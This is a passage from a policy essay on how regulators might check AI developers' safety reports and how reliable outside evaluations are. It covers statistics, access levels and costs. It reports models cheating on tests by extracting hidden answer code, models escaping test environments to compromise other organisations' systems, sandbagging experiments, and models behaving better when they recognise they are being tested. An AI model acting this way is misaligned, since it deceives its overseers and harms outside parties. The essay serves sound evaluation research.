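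The tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi models are less useful as checks on a developer. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 the British and American government testers assessed the hacking abilities of its successor, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 had done well on general benchmarks but trailed the best American models by a wide margin at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. General scores would therefore have been a poor guide to its hacking abilities. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the testers' overall estimate for Kimi K3 relied on a single benchmark, so the comparison was also rough.

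### Dangerous abilities and safeguards

Nearly all these benchmark disputes are about developers making their models look too capable. But π mostly concerns the opposite error, making a model look less dangerous than it is. A company that wants customers has reason to overstate its model's skill at mathematics and understate its skill with pathogens. Exaggerated benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how often a company understates danger, though they show which methods it could use.

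The UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra is more relevant. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the model as its "most aligned". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding on unrequested supply-chain attacks, even if OpenAI's figures are correct. Whether the report counts as wrong depends on what a regulator would have decided after reading it. The error matters if the regulator would have let Astra run with little supervision.

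Outsiders have also found flaws in developers' safeguards. METR found some in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, and METR and Redwood found some in OpenAI's. These look like honest errors. But a flaw in a safeguard doesn't make a developer's report false if the report claimed only that the safeguard reduced the risk.

Anthropic downgraded a reassuring safety verdict from February when it disclosed the lapse with its bioweapon classifiers. This is the clearest case of such a verdict proving wrong, and it did not come from a re-test.

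Developers also disclosed the summer's most serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each revealed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Although Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified most of what had happened inside the laboratories. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz gives the companies credit for reporting the incidents but objects that voluntary disclosure shows that errors occur, not how many others a company missed or kept quiet about.

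Small corrections can be informative too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that the company changed several figures within hours. The rate at which Astra made things up fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of building cyberattacks, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might restore the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The lower score is the right one for customers, but the higher one may be more relevant to a regulator worried about theft or about what a model does inside the company.

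OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to reflect its best estimates. Some changes favoured Anthropic's models, which fits that explanation, but many made Astra look better. An outsider can seldom tell an honest correction from a search for better numbers without seeing every run. This also makes it hard to count how often developers deceive. No comparison described so far proves that a developer lied about a dangerous ability, and California's suit against OpenAI is unresolved.

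### What the reports leave out

A missing result can mislead a regulator as much as a false one. Z.ai published no benchmark results for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, safeguards, or whether attackers could hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI found that it hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, never refused any of 10 tasks in building attacks, and answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Because Z.ai had made no claims on these points, a regulator that counted only false statements would have recorded no error.

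Other reports give a result without enough detail to check it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University told Forlini that Astra's system card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up, and omitted even the number of questions. A 2% error rate measured on 100 questions is much less precise than one measured on 10,000.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. It argues that publishing more detail matters partly because developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, and a wider group of reviewers might notice what they missed. But the developer's staff, who are also under time pressure, would have to provide that detail.

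Developers' safety frameworks have larger gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" to reserve the right to decide later whether to take steps as important as pausing development. If a developer's framework doesn't define what counts as too dangerous, an outsider can't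 show that the developer's verdict is wrong.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. The scoring criteria also come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Still, the low scores suggest that many reports are too vague to be wrong, which would make π misleadingly low.

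### Why these cases give no rate

The share of failures among the cases above can't tell us how often developers' reports are wrong overall, because nobody chose the cases at random. Outsiders tend to check claims that look doubtful, and disagreements are more newsworthy than agreements.

Suppose 3 of 100 reports are wrong. Outsiders check the 10 that look most suspicious, which include 2 of the 3 wrong ones. They find errors in 20% of the reports they check, although the true rate is 3%. If they publish both checks that found errors but only 4 of the 8 that didn't, 33% of the published checks will show an error.

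When ARC Prize tested o3 at its highest reasoning effort, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would have lowered the score to about 30%. The puzzles it finished first also tended to be easier, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

Selection can also make reports look more accurate than they are, because outsiders check the claims that are easy to check. An unreleased OpenAI model solved 10 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can verify in minutes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* points out that biotechnology and defence have no comparable check. A long run of confirmed proofs would therefore be almost no evidence that developers' reports on CB-2 are accurate.

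Access also affects which models get re-tested. CAISI could download DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on its own servers without asking anyone. Testers of closed models usually need the developer's cooperation. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks, often through a shared connection with usage limits. The models easiest to re-test are therefore not necessarily the ones whose reports matter most.

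Re-tests may not be a neutral check on developers' results. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the same competitive pressures shape AI models and the tests used to judge them. OpenAI commissioned and paid for FrontierMath, for example, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough (*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*). Epoch still published a low score for o3. But if developers and outsiders use the same flawed benchmark, agreement between their results is weak evidence that the results are right.

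### How many re-tests it would take

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by choosing reports at random and re-testing them. It would then face a shortage of reports. If the true error rate is π and every re-test is perfect, the chance that n random re-tests all come out clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest value of π that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

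If a regulator re-tests 20 reports and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of reports that are wrong is about 14%, so the regulator still cannot rule out that one report in eight is wrong. Re-tests also miss some errors. If each detects only a fraction s of wrong reports, the regulator has to divide the bound by s, as the table shows.

| Clean re-tests | Upper bound on π if re-tests are perfect | If s is 0.7 | If s is 0.4 |
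|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 65% |
| 20 | 14% | 20% | 35% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3.7% |

The regulator in the example could stop testing once the bound fell below 1.5%. That would take about 200 clean re-tests if the re-tests were perfect, about 285 if s were 0.7, and about 500 if s were 0.4. With 20 new models a year, a regulator that re-tested every one would take 10 years to reach 200. At six re-tests a year it would take more than 33 years, and by then the early results would describe models and methods that nobody used any more.

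Finding an error does not help much either. If one of 20 perfect re-tests found a wrong report, the natural estimate of π would be 5%, but the 90% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 22%. That interval is wider than the range of π values for which the example's test is worth its cost.

The calculation also assumes that reports are right or wrong independently of one another, but reports on similar models, such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, may well be right or wrong together. If 20 reports came in five groups of four, and the reports in each group were always either all right or all wrong, 20 clean re-tests would provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, and the upper bound would be 45%.

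An upper bound on π differs from a regulator's average estimate, which, with so little data, depends mostly on what the regulator believed beforehand. Suppose one regulator begins by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 20 perfect re-tests that find no errors, its average estimate is 4.5%. Another begins with an estimate of 2%, held about as firmly as if it had already seen one wrong report in 50. The same re-tests lower its estimate to 1.4%. In the example, the first regulator should keep testing and the second should stop.

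Re-testing individual results instead of whole reports would produce a larger sample, because a system card contains many results. A regulator could learn fairly quickly how often scores fail to reproduce. That rate would be useful, but it is not π, because weak elicitation can make a report's verdict wrong even when every score is accurate, and a wrong score may not change the verdict.

### What a random programme would record

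A useful programme would list every safety claim that developers had made and pick claims to re-test at random. Before each re-test, the regulator would write down the exact claim, the decision that depended on it, and what result would count as an error. Otherwise it could argue afterwards about whether a gap like the one between OpenAI's and the UK institute's findings on Astra mattered.

It would then test the model twice. The first run would copy the developer's conditions as closely as possible to check whether the published result was accurate. The second would use the best methods the tester could find to check whether the conclusion was true. If the model matched the developer's score in the first run but showed a dangerous ability in the second, that would suggest the developer's elicitation was weak. A mismatch in the first run would suggest an error in the report or an undisclosed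 test condition.

For both runs, the tester would have to record the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, the harness and prompts, the limits on time and computing, the number of questions and attempts, and how it graded the answers. Each of the cases above depended on at least one of these details or on the choice of test. The regulator would also need a list from the developer of every relevant test it had run, including unpublished ones, because the regulator can't detect selective reporting from the reported results alone. It should also keep every version of the report, since the figures may change after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI has suggested that developers explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

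When a regulator's results differ from a developer's, the regulator should record the step at which they diverged. *Declare and Justify* (2024) divides a test of dangerous abilities into four steps: identify how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. Rerunning the third step would not reveal whether the developer had overlooked a danger in the first or designed a poor task in the second. The regulator should also check its own work before blaming the developer, because outside tests have flaws too.

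Finally, the programme should publish a count of all its re-tests, including those that matched the developer's result, even if the details of a weapons test must stay secret. The count should also include re-tests that were not completed because the developer refused access or the tester ran out of time. If these were left out, a developer could keep its apparent error rate low by blocking the re-tests it expected to contradict its results.

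## How often independent evaluations are wrong

Independent tests can also be wrong, so a regulator that re-tests a model needs to know how far to trust the result. The invented example assumes a test that catches 70% of the dangers a developer missed and wrongly flags 5% of safe models. Nobody has measured either figure for frontier models, but research from 2025 and 2026 shows several ways in which evaluations fail, often with no sign to the evaluator that anything is wrong.

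### What a clean result is worth

When a test raises no alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous anyway is:

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

If a model has a 2% probability of being dangerous (π), and a test detects 70% of dangerous models (s) and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones (f), a clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 0.6%. If the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, the probability falls to about 1.3%, so nearly two-thirds of the original risk remains after the regulator has paid for the test.

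An evaluator's overall record can be a poor guide to s, the share of dangerous models missed by developers that the evaluator catches. Suppose 100 models are dangerous and developers' own tests catch 80 of them. An evaluator that copies those tests might catch 76 of the 80 but only 2 of the 20 that developers missed. An evaluator that designs its own tests might catch 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. The first evaluator catches more of the dangerous models in total (78 against 70), but its s is only 10%, compared with 70% for the second. A clean result from the first evaluator lowers the probability of danger only from 2% to 1.9%.

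The same problem limits how much a second evaluation can add. If two teams each have an s of 0.7 and make their mistakes independently, two clean results leave a 0.2% chance of danger. If they always miss the same dangers and raise the same false alarms, the second result adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.6%. A regulator should therefore prefer evaluators whose methods differ from the developer's and from one another's, even if they score slightly worse overall.

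### Access and time

How much an evaluator can find depends partly on the access the developer gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of evaluator access, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels discussed earlier.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What an evaluator can find |
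|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send queries, read answers and reasoning, use helpful-only versions, switch classifiers off | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Obvious vulnerabilities and a rough level of ability |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also a detailed description of the developer's test methods | More precise estimates, and harmful behaviour that ordinary queries don't bring out |
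| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | Dangers that queries miss entirely, and possible signs of hidden ability |

AL1 might be enough for a minor update. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for a model that is significantly more capable and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 now, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The European Commission's new powers would allow such access.

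All three levels assume that evaluators have at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed. They are therefore likely to use familiar tests, which are the most likely to miss the problems the developer missed.

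Documents can't fully replace access to a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff.

### Weak elicitation and cheating

Even an evaluator with good access can underestimate a model if the questions don't suit it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, they found that the fixed set could understate a model's skill by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.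 The fixed set worked well for GPT-5.4 and badly for some others, and nobody could have known in advance which models it would suit.

Cheating creates a different problem, because the evaluator has to decide how to score it. METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

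| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

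A single number can't measure both whether a model can do long tasks without cheating and whether it could carry out cyberattacks. The usual method seems right for the first, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks might take the cheating more seriously, because breaking into a test environment is itself a form of hacking.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on long-term trends and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That was a sensible use of the available evidence, but it made the conclusion less independent. If OpenAI's scores had understated Sol's abilities, METR could have underestimated them too.

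### Models that recognise tests

Li and colleagues found evaluation awareness in all 12 models they studied, meaning that each could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. The study used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest.

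This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports more direct evidence from its work with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who relied on the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the rate by almost half.

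A model's reasoning won't always reveal that it recognizes a test. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found internal signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six smaller models with downloadable weights. Each model's internal states differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint of the difference. Prompts with the strongest internal signal were barely more likely than others to produce a comment about testing.

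The internal signal in those results may partly reflect differences in style, because the test prompts came from well-known benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A model may recognise a test, mention it or act on it, and a low rate of one doesn't guarantee a low rate of the others.

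Evaluation awareness can also cause false alarms. A model may misbehave because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no real consequences. The UK institute's finding on GPT-6 Astra could be a false alarm of this kind, since those attacks took place in simulation. But that would not be very reassuring, because a model could also mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

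Perfect behaviour by a model is therefore hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own testers, including tools that suppress a model's awareness of testing. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this change, but the o3 experiment supports its case because nobody could have edited the model's reasoning with ordinary access. Chiodo would instead sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Road tests exposed Volkswagen in much the same way. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use can't reveal new problems before they happen.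 A regulator probably needs both tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging is a more serious worry than ordinary evaluation awareness for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that deliberately fails such a test looks just like one that lacks the ability. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes an experiment on whether testers could tell the difference. One team at the institute prepared five models, some of which would hide their abilities during tests, and another team used 10 methods to try to identify which ones were doing so.

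The testers classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once they could fine-tune the models, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a summary on a web forum. Three of the five were honest, so the testers would have done better by calling every model honest.

Methods that used only the models' answers were almost useless for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Examining the models' internal states worked better but sometimes flagged honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. It also suggests that ordinary prompting had underestimated some of the honest models.

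For a regulator, restoring the ability may matter more than explaining why it was missing. If a model can help with a weapon after a little extra training, the regulator needs to know, whether or not the model was sandbagging. But the method requires a correct example, which may not exist for an open-ended task such as designing a novel weapon. It also requires fine-tuning access, which few outside evaluators have.

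The experiment doesn't provide a figure for s. It involved five models, and the institute artificially made them hide their abilities. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might leave more clues in its reasoning. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a poor score from black-box testing as proof that a model lacks an ability.

### Broken questions

Some tests give wrong results because their questions are flawed. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare models. Each problem comes with automated checks for whether a solution works. To build the set, experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each, and kept those that seemed sound.

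OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not mention.

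OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a model, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark may be much lower. But the 82 flawed problems it found, 59.4% of the 138 audited, make up about 16% of the full set. A programmer who always wrote correct code and never guessed the hidden requirements could therefore have scored at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

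Some models could pass the flawed checks because they had seen the answers. The problems came from public software projects, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce an original fix or specific wording from some of them. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. The same benchmark could therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's, and a regulator could not have told from the scores which models were affected in which way.

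OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. These benchmarks test ordinary programming, and they have public questions and thousands of users who can report mistakes. Tests of weapons-related abilities have few users and often secret questions, so their flaws could last longer. A regulator should probably have a separate team solve a sample of the tasks and inspect every failure before it concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

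### Failures too rare to see

A perfectly designed test can still miss something that seldom happens. The upper bound used earlier for clean re-tests of developers' reports also works for a model's failure rate, r, after n independent trials with no failure. When n is large, it simplifies to:

r ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
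|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Small tests can miss rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's simulation of Astra at work flagged serious misbehaviour in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a test with 1,000 tasks would more likely than not have found none.

Automated tests can sometimes include enough trials to rule out rare failures, but expert red teaming can't. If each trial took a biologist one hour, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 hours, even if no failures occurred.

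The bound also depends on assumptions that often fail. If graders recognise only 70% of failures, the bound rises to about 4.3/n. If most of the trials are variations on a few prompts, the effective number of trials is much smaller than n. The trials must also resemble real use, but attackers deliberately look for the unusual prompts that work. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, even an attacker who tries prompts at random has about a 63% chance of beating it within 10,000 tries. Evaluators therefore need to search for failures as an attacker would, as well as count them in ordinary use.

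### Are better models harder to audit?

In the preprint *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) claims to prove that auditing a model's calibration becomes harder as the model improves. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 90 of them are correct.

Wang considers an auditor with m questions whose correct answers are known and a model with an error rate of ε. In the worst case, the auditor's error in estimating the average gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to:

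(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Here L limits how sharply the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. Wang also finds a threshold near mε = 1, where mε is the number of errors the auditor expects to see in the whole sample. Below that threshold, no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the auditor needs at least about 1,000 questions to detect such a gap.

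The threshold is plausible and fits the simpler arithmetic above. When mε is 1, the auditor has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one error. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs about three times as many questions.

Better models are harder to audit only if the auditor wants a margin of error that shrinks along with ε. By Wang's formula, if the number of questions stays the same, the estimate becomes more accurate as ε falls. A shrinking margin is reasonable when each remaining error could be a disaster, but less so for a general-knowledge quiz.

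The practical results are weaker than the theorem. Wang reports that typical improvements on 7 of 11 major benchmarks are too small to verify. But the theorem gives the smallest verifiable improvement only up to an unknown constant, which Wang sets to 1. Many of the improvements also appear to be gains in accuracy, which is easier to measure than calibration. Wang lists improvements of 0.05 to 0.15 on SWE-bench Verified as unverifiable, yet the preprint's formula for accuracy gives a minimum of about 0.04. In the preprint's comparison of frontier models' accuracy, 77% of the differences were large enough to verify.

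Wang also claims that a model's assessment of itself, without correct answers to compare it with, provides "exactly zero information" about calibration. The proof uses two hypothetical situations in which a model's outputs are identical but its accuracy differs. Nobody could distinguish the two from the outputs alone, so the worst-case result is correct, but it doesn't show that self-assessment is useless in practice. The experiments offered in support mostly find no statistically significant correlations, but some had far too little data to detect any. One correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67, which implies about three data points.

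The larger problem for a regulator is that calibration doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A perfectly calibrated model could still help someone make a weapon. Wang's theorem that access to a model's inner workings seldom helps also concerns calibration, so it is little evidence of whether such access would reveal sandbagging. The preprint's advice to report the smallest difference a test could detect is still good, and regulators could apply it to tests of dangerous abilities too.

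### Can an evaluation show that a model is safe?

*Declare and Justify*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an evaluation can't support a claim of safety unless the developer states and justifies the assumptions behind it. A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and have brought out its full ability. The task must also be one that any dangerous model would be able to do. For CB-2, this would mean showing that a model that fails the RNA task could not help design a weapon by some other route.

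The paper says that evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. It says they are less likely to manage this for models that act on their own, because a model might find a method that no human had considered. It proposes that outside experts review the assumptions and that regulators halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

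Defenders of testing can reply that regulators have to make decisions anyway, and an imperfect test may improve them. In the invented example, a test with an s of 0.4 was worth $23 million before subtracting its cost, even though it missed most of the dangers. *Declare and Justify* itself accepts that evaluations provide useful information and that developers should probably run them even when they can't justify every assumption.

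This reply is convincing if the regulator estimates s realistically. In the example, the test has no value unless s is above about 0.16. An evaluator that copied the developer's methods and had an s of 0.1 would be useless, and a regulator that believed s was 0.7 could do harm by relaxing safeguards after a clean result. A regulator could estimate s better by giving evaluators models with known, deliberately hidden flaws that the developer's usual tests don't catch.

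Stating assumptions also matters less when evaluators report a danger than when they report finding none. If evaluators get a model to produce a working plan for an attack, nobody needs to know whether they tried every prompt or thought of every threat. They only have to show that the plan works and that the model would help in the same way outside the test.

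## What evaluations cost and whether anyone acts on them

Getting a model to produce a working attack plan can take experts weeks, and the result protects people only if the developer or a government acts on it. In the invented example, a test cost $35 million, including the cost of the delay. No full account of what a serious evaluation costs seems to be public, but there are enough partial figures for a rough estimate.

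### Staff

Apart from delay, staff are probably the largest cost of an evaluation. In early 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated how many people it would take to audit a single model if the risks from AI remained high. Expert red teaming would take 10 to 100 people for a month, judging the evidence 3 to 20, and managing the project 2 to 5. Running standard question sets would take 1 to 3 people for a week. The four tasks together would take about 15 to 126 person-months.

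These were rough guesses about a new field. Adding up the low ends and the high ends also exaggerates the spread, because the four parts are unlikely to all reach the same extreme.

The same paper cites average salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers. If benefits, equipment and management double that, a tester costs about $25,000 to $30,000 a month, and the staff for one evaluation cost roughly $0.4 million to $4 million.

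A regulator with enough funding may still fail to hire qualified testers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology director, told a House committee in July that they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Agents also take more work to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, notes that an agent may book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step (Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). METR and Redwood used AI agents for much of this review when they investigated OpenAI, which is one reason a six-day visit used about $400,000 in computing credits.

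### Computing

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually clear figures for computing costs. The benchmark has 68 unsolved mathematics problems, and each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The run on GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, and the model solved two problems.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, and total spending passed $220,000. Each of these solutions cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have stopped every successful attempt before it finished. A regulator that tested for a dangerous ability on the smaller budget could have concluded that the model lacked it. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee success, because Epoch also made 172 attempts on problems that Astra never solved.

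*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles. At that price, a set of 100 would cost $300,000.

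A regulator that tests new frontier models faces the rising price. A run that costs $20,000 this year would cost $60,000 next year at the low end of that range and $360,000 at the high end. After three years at the high end it would cost $117 million, an implausible figure that suggests the trend can't be extrapolated that far. The falling price helps once testers have found a dangerous ability in an expensive model, because they can then check cheaply whether it has spread to smaller ones.

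### Laboratories, security and the developer's time

Computer-based tests can't settle some questions about biological weapons, because a model's advice may look good and still not help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Between June and August 2025, some worked with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. With so few successes, even a trial of this size could not measure a modest effect precisely. Developers had also released better models before the results came out.

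The cost of that trial does not appear to be public. If pay, supervision, materials and laboratory space came to between $5,000 and $20,000 per participant, a similar trial would cost about $0.8 million to $3 million.

The cost of security is even harder to estimate. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on discussions with 39 experts to match types of access to their risks and to ways of reducing them. A tester who only sends queries to a model needs little more than a secure account, but one who holds the weights needs protection against foreign intelligence services. A government laboratory that already handles secrets could spread the cost of that protection over many tests, while a small non-profit would have to pay to build it from scratch.

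Developers also have to provide the model versions and kinds of access listed in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a summary of the UK institute's early experience. They often have a helpful-only version already, so the additional work may mostly be setting up access, answering questions and reviewing the report. The cost in the table is based on an assumed 4 to 20 person-months of this work, at $50,000 per person-month.

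| Item | Basis | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 15–126 person-months | $0.4–4 million |
| Computing | Epoch AI's runs and METR's credits | $20,000–500,000 |
| Developer's staff | Assumed, no published figure | $0.2–1 million |
| Laboratory trial, if needed | Assumed cost for 153 participants | $0.8–3 million |
| Secure premises | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Delay | Unpublished | Nothing to tens of millions |

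An evaluation would cost about $0.6 million to $5.5 million, or $1.4 million to $8.5 million with a laboratory trial, not counting premises and delay. So most of the $35 million in the invented example would have to come from delay.

If the test caused no delay and cost $5 million, the regulator in the example should run it whenever π, the chance that the developer's report is wrong, is between about 0.6% and 16.5%, a wider range than at $35 million. Under those conditions, even the poor test that detected only 40% of missed dangers would be worth running.

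### What public budgets would buy

The Associated Press reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029/30. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the gap at almost six to one. It also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

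At the staff costs above, $10 million would pay for between 3 and 26 evaluations a year if CAISSI spent nothing on computing, research or anything else. Private capacity isn't large either. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least five evaluation reports from 2025 and two from the first nine months of 2026, though METR also does other kinds of assessment.

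A bill before Congress would give CAISSI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. Even that would be small compared with the losses in the example, where a single dangerous release costs $5 billion on average. Planned British funding is flat, and DSIT says it is meant to maintain current operations. Rising computing prices might not matter much at first, because staff cost more than computing, but at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, computing could take up most of the budget within a few years.

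### Pricing a day of delay

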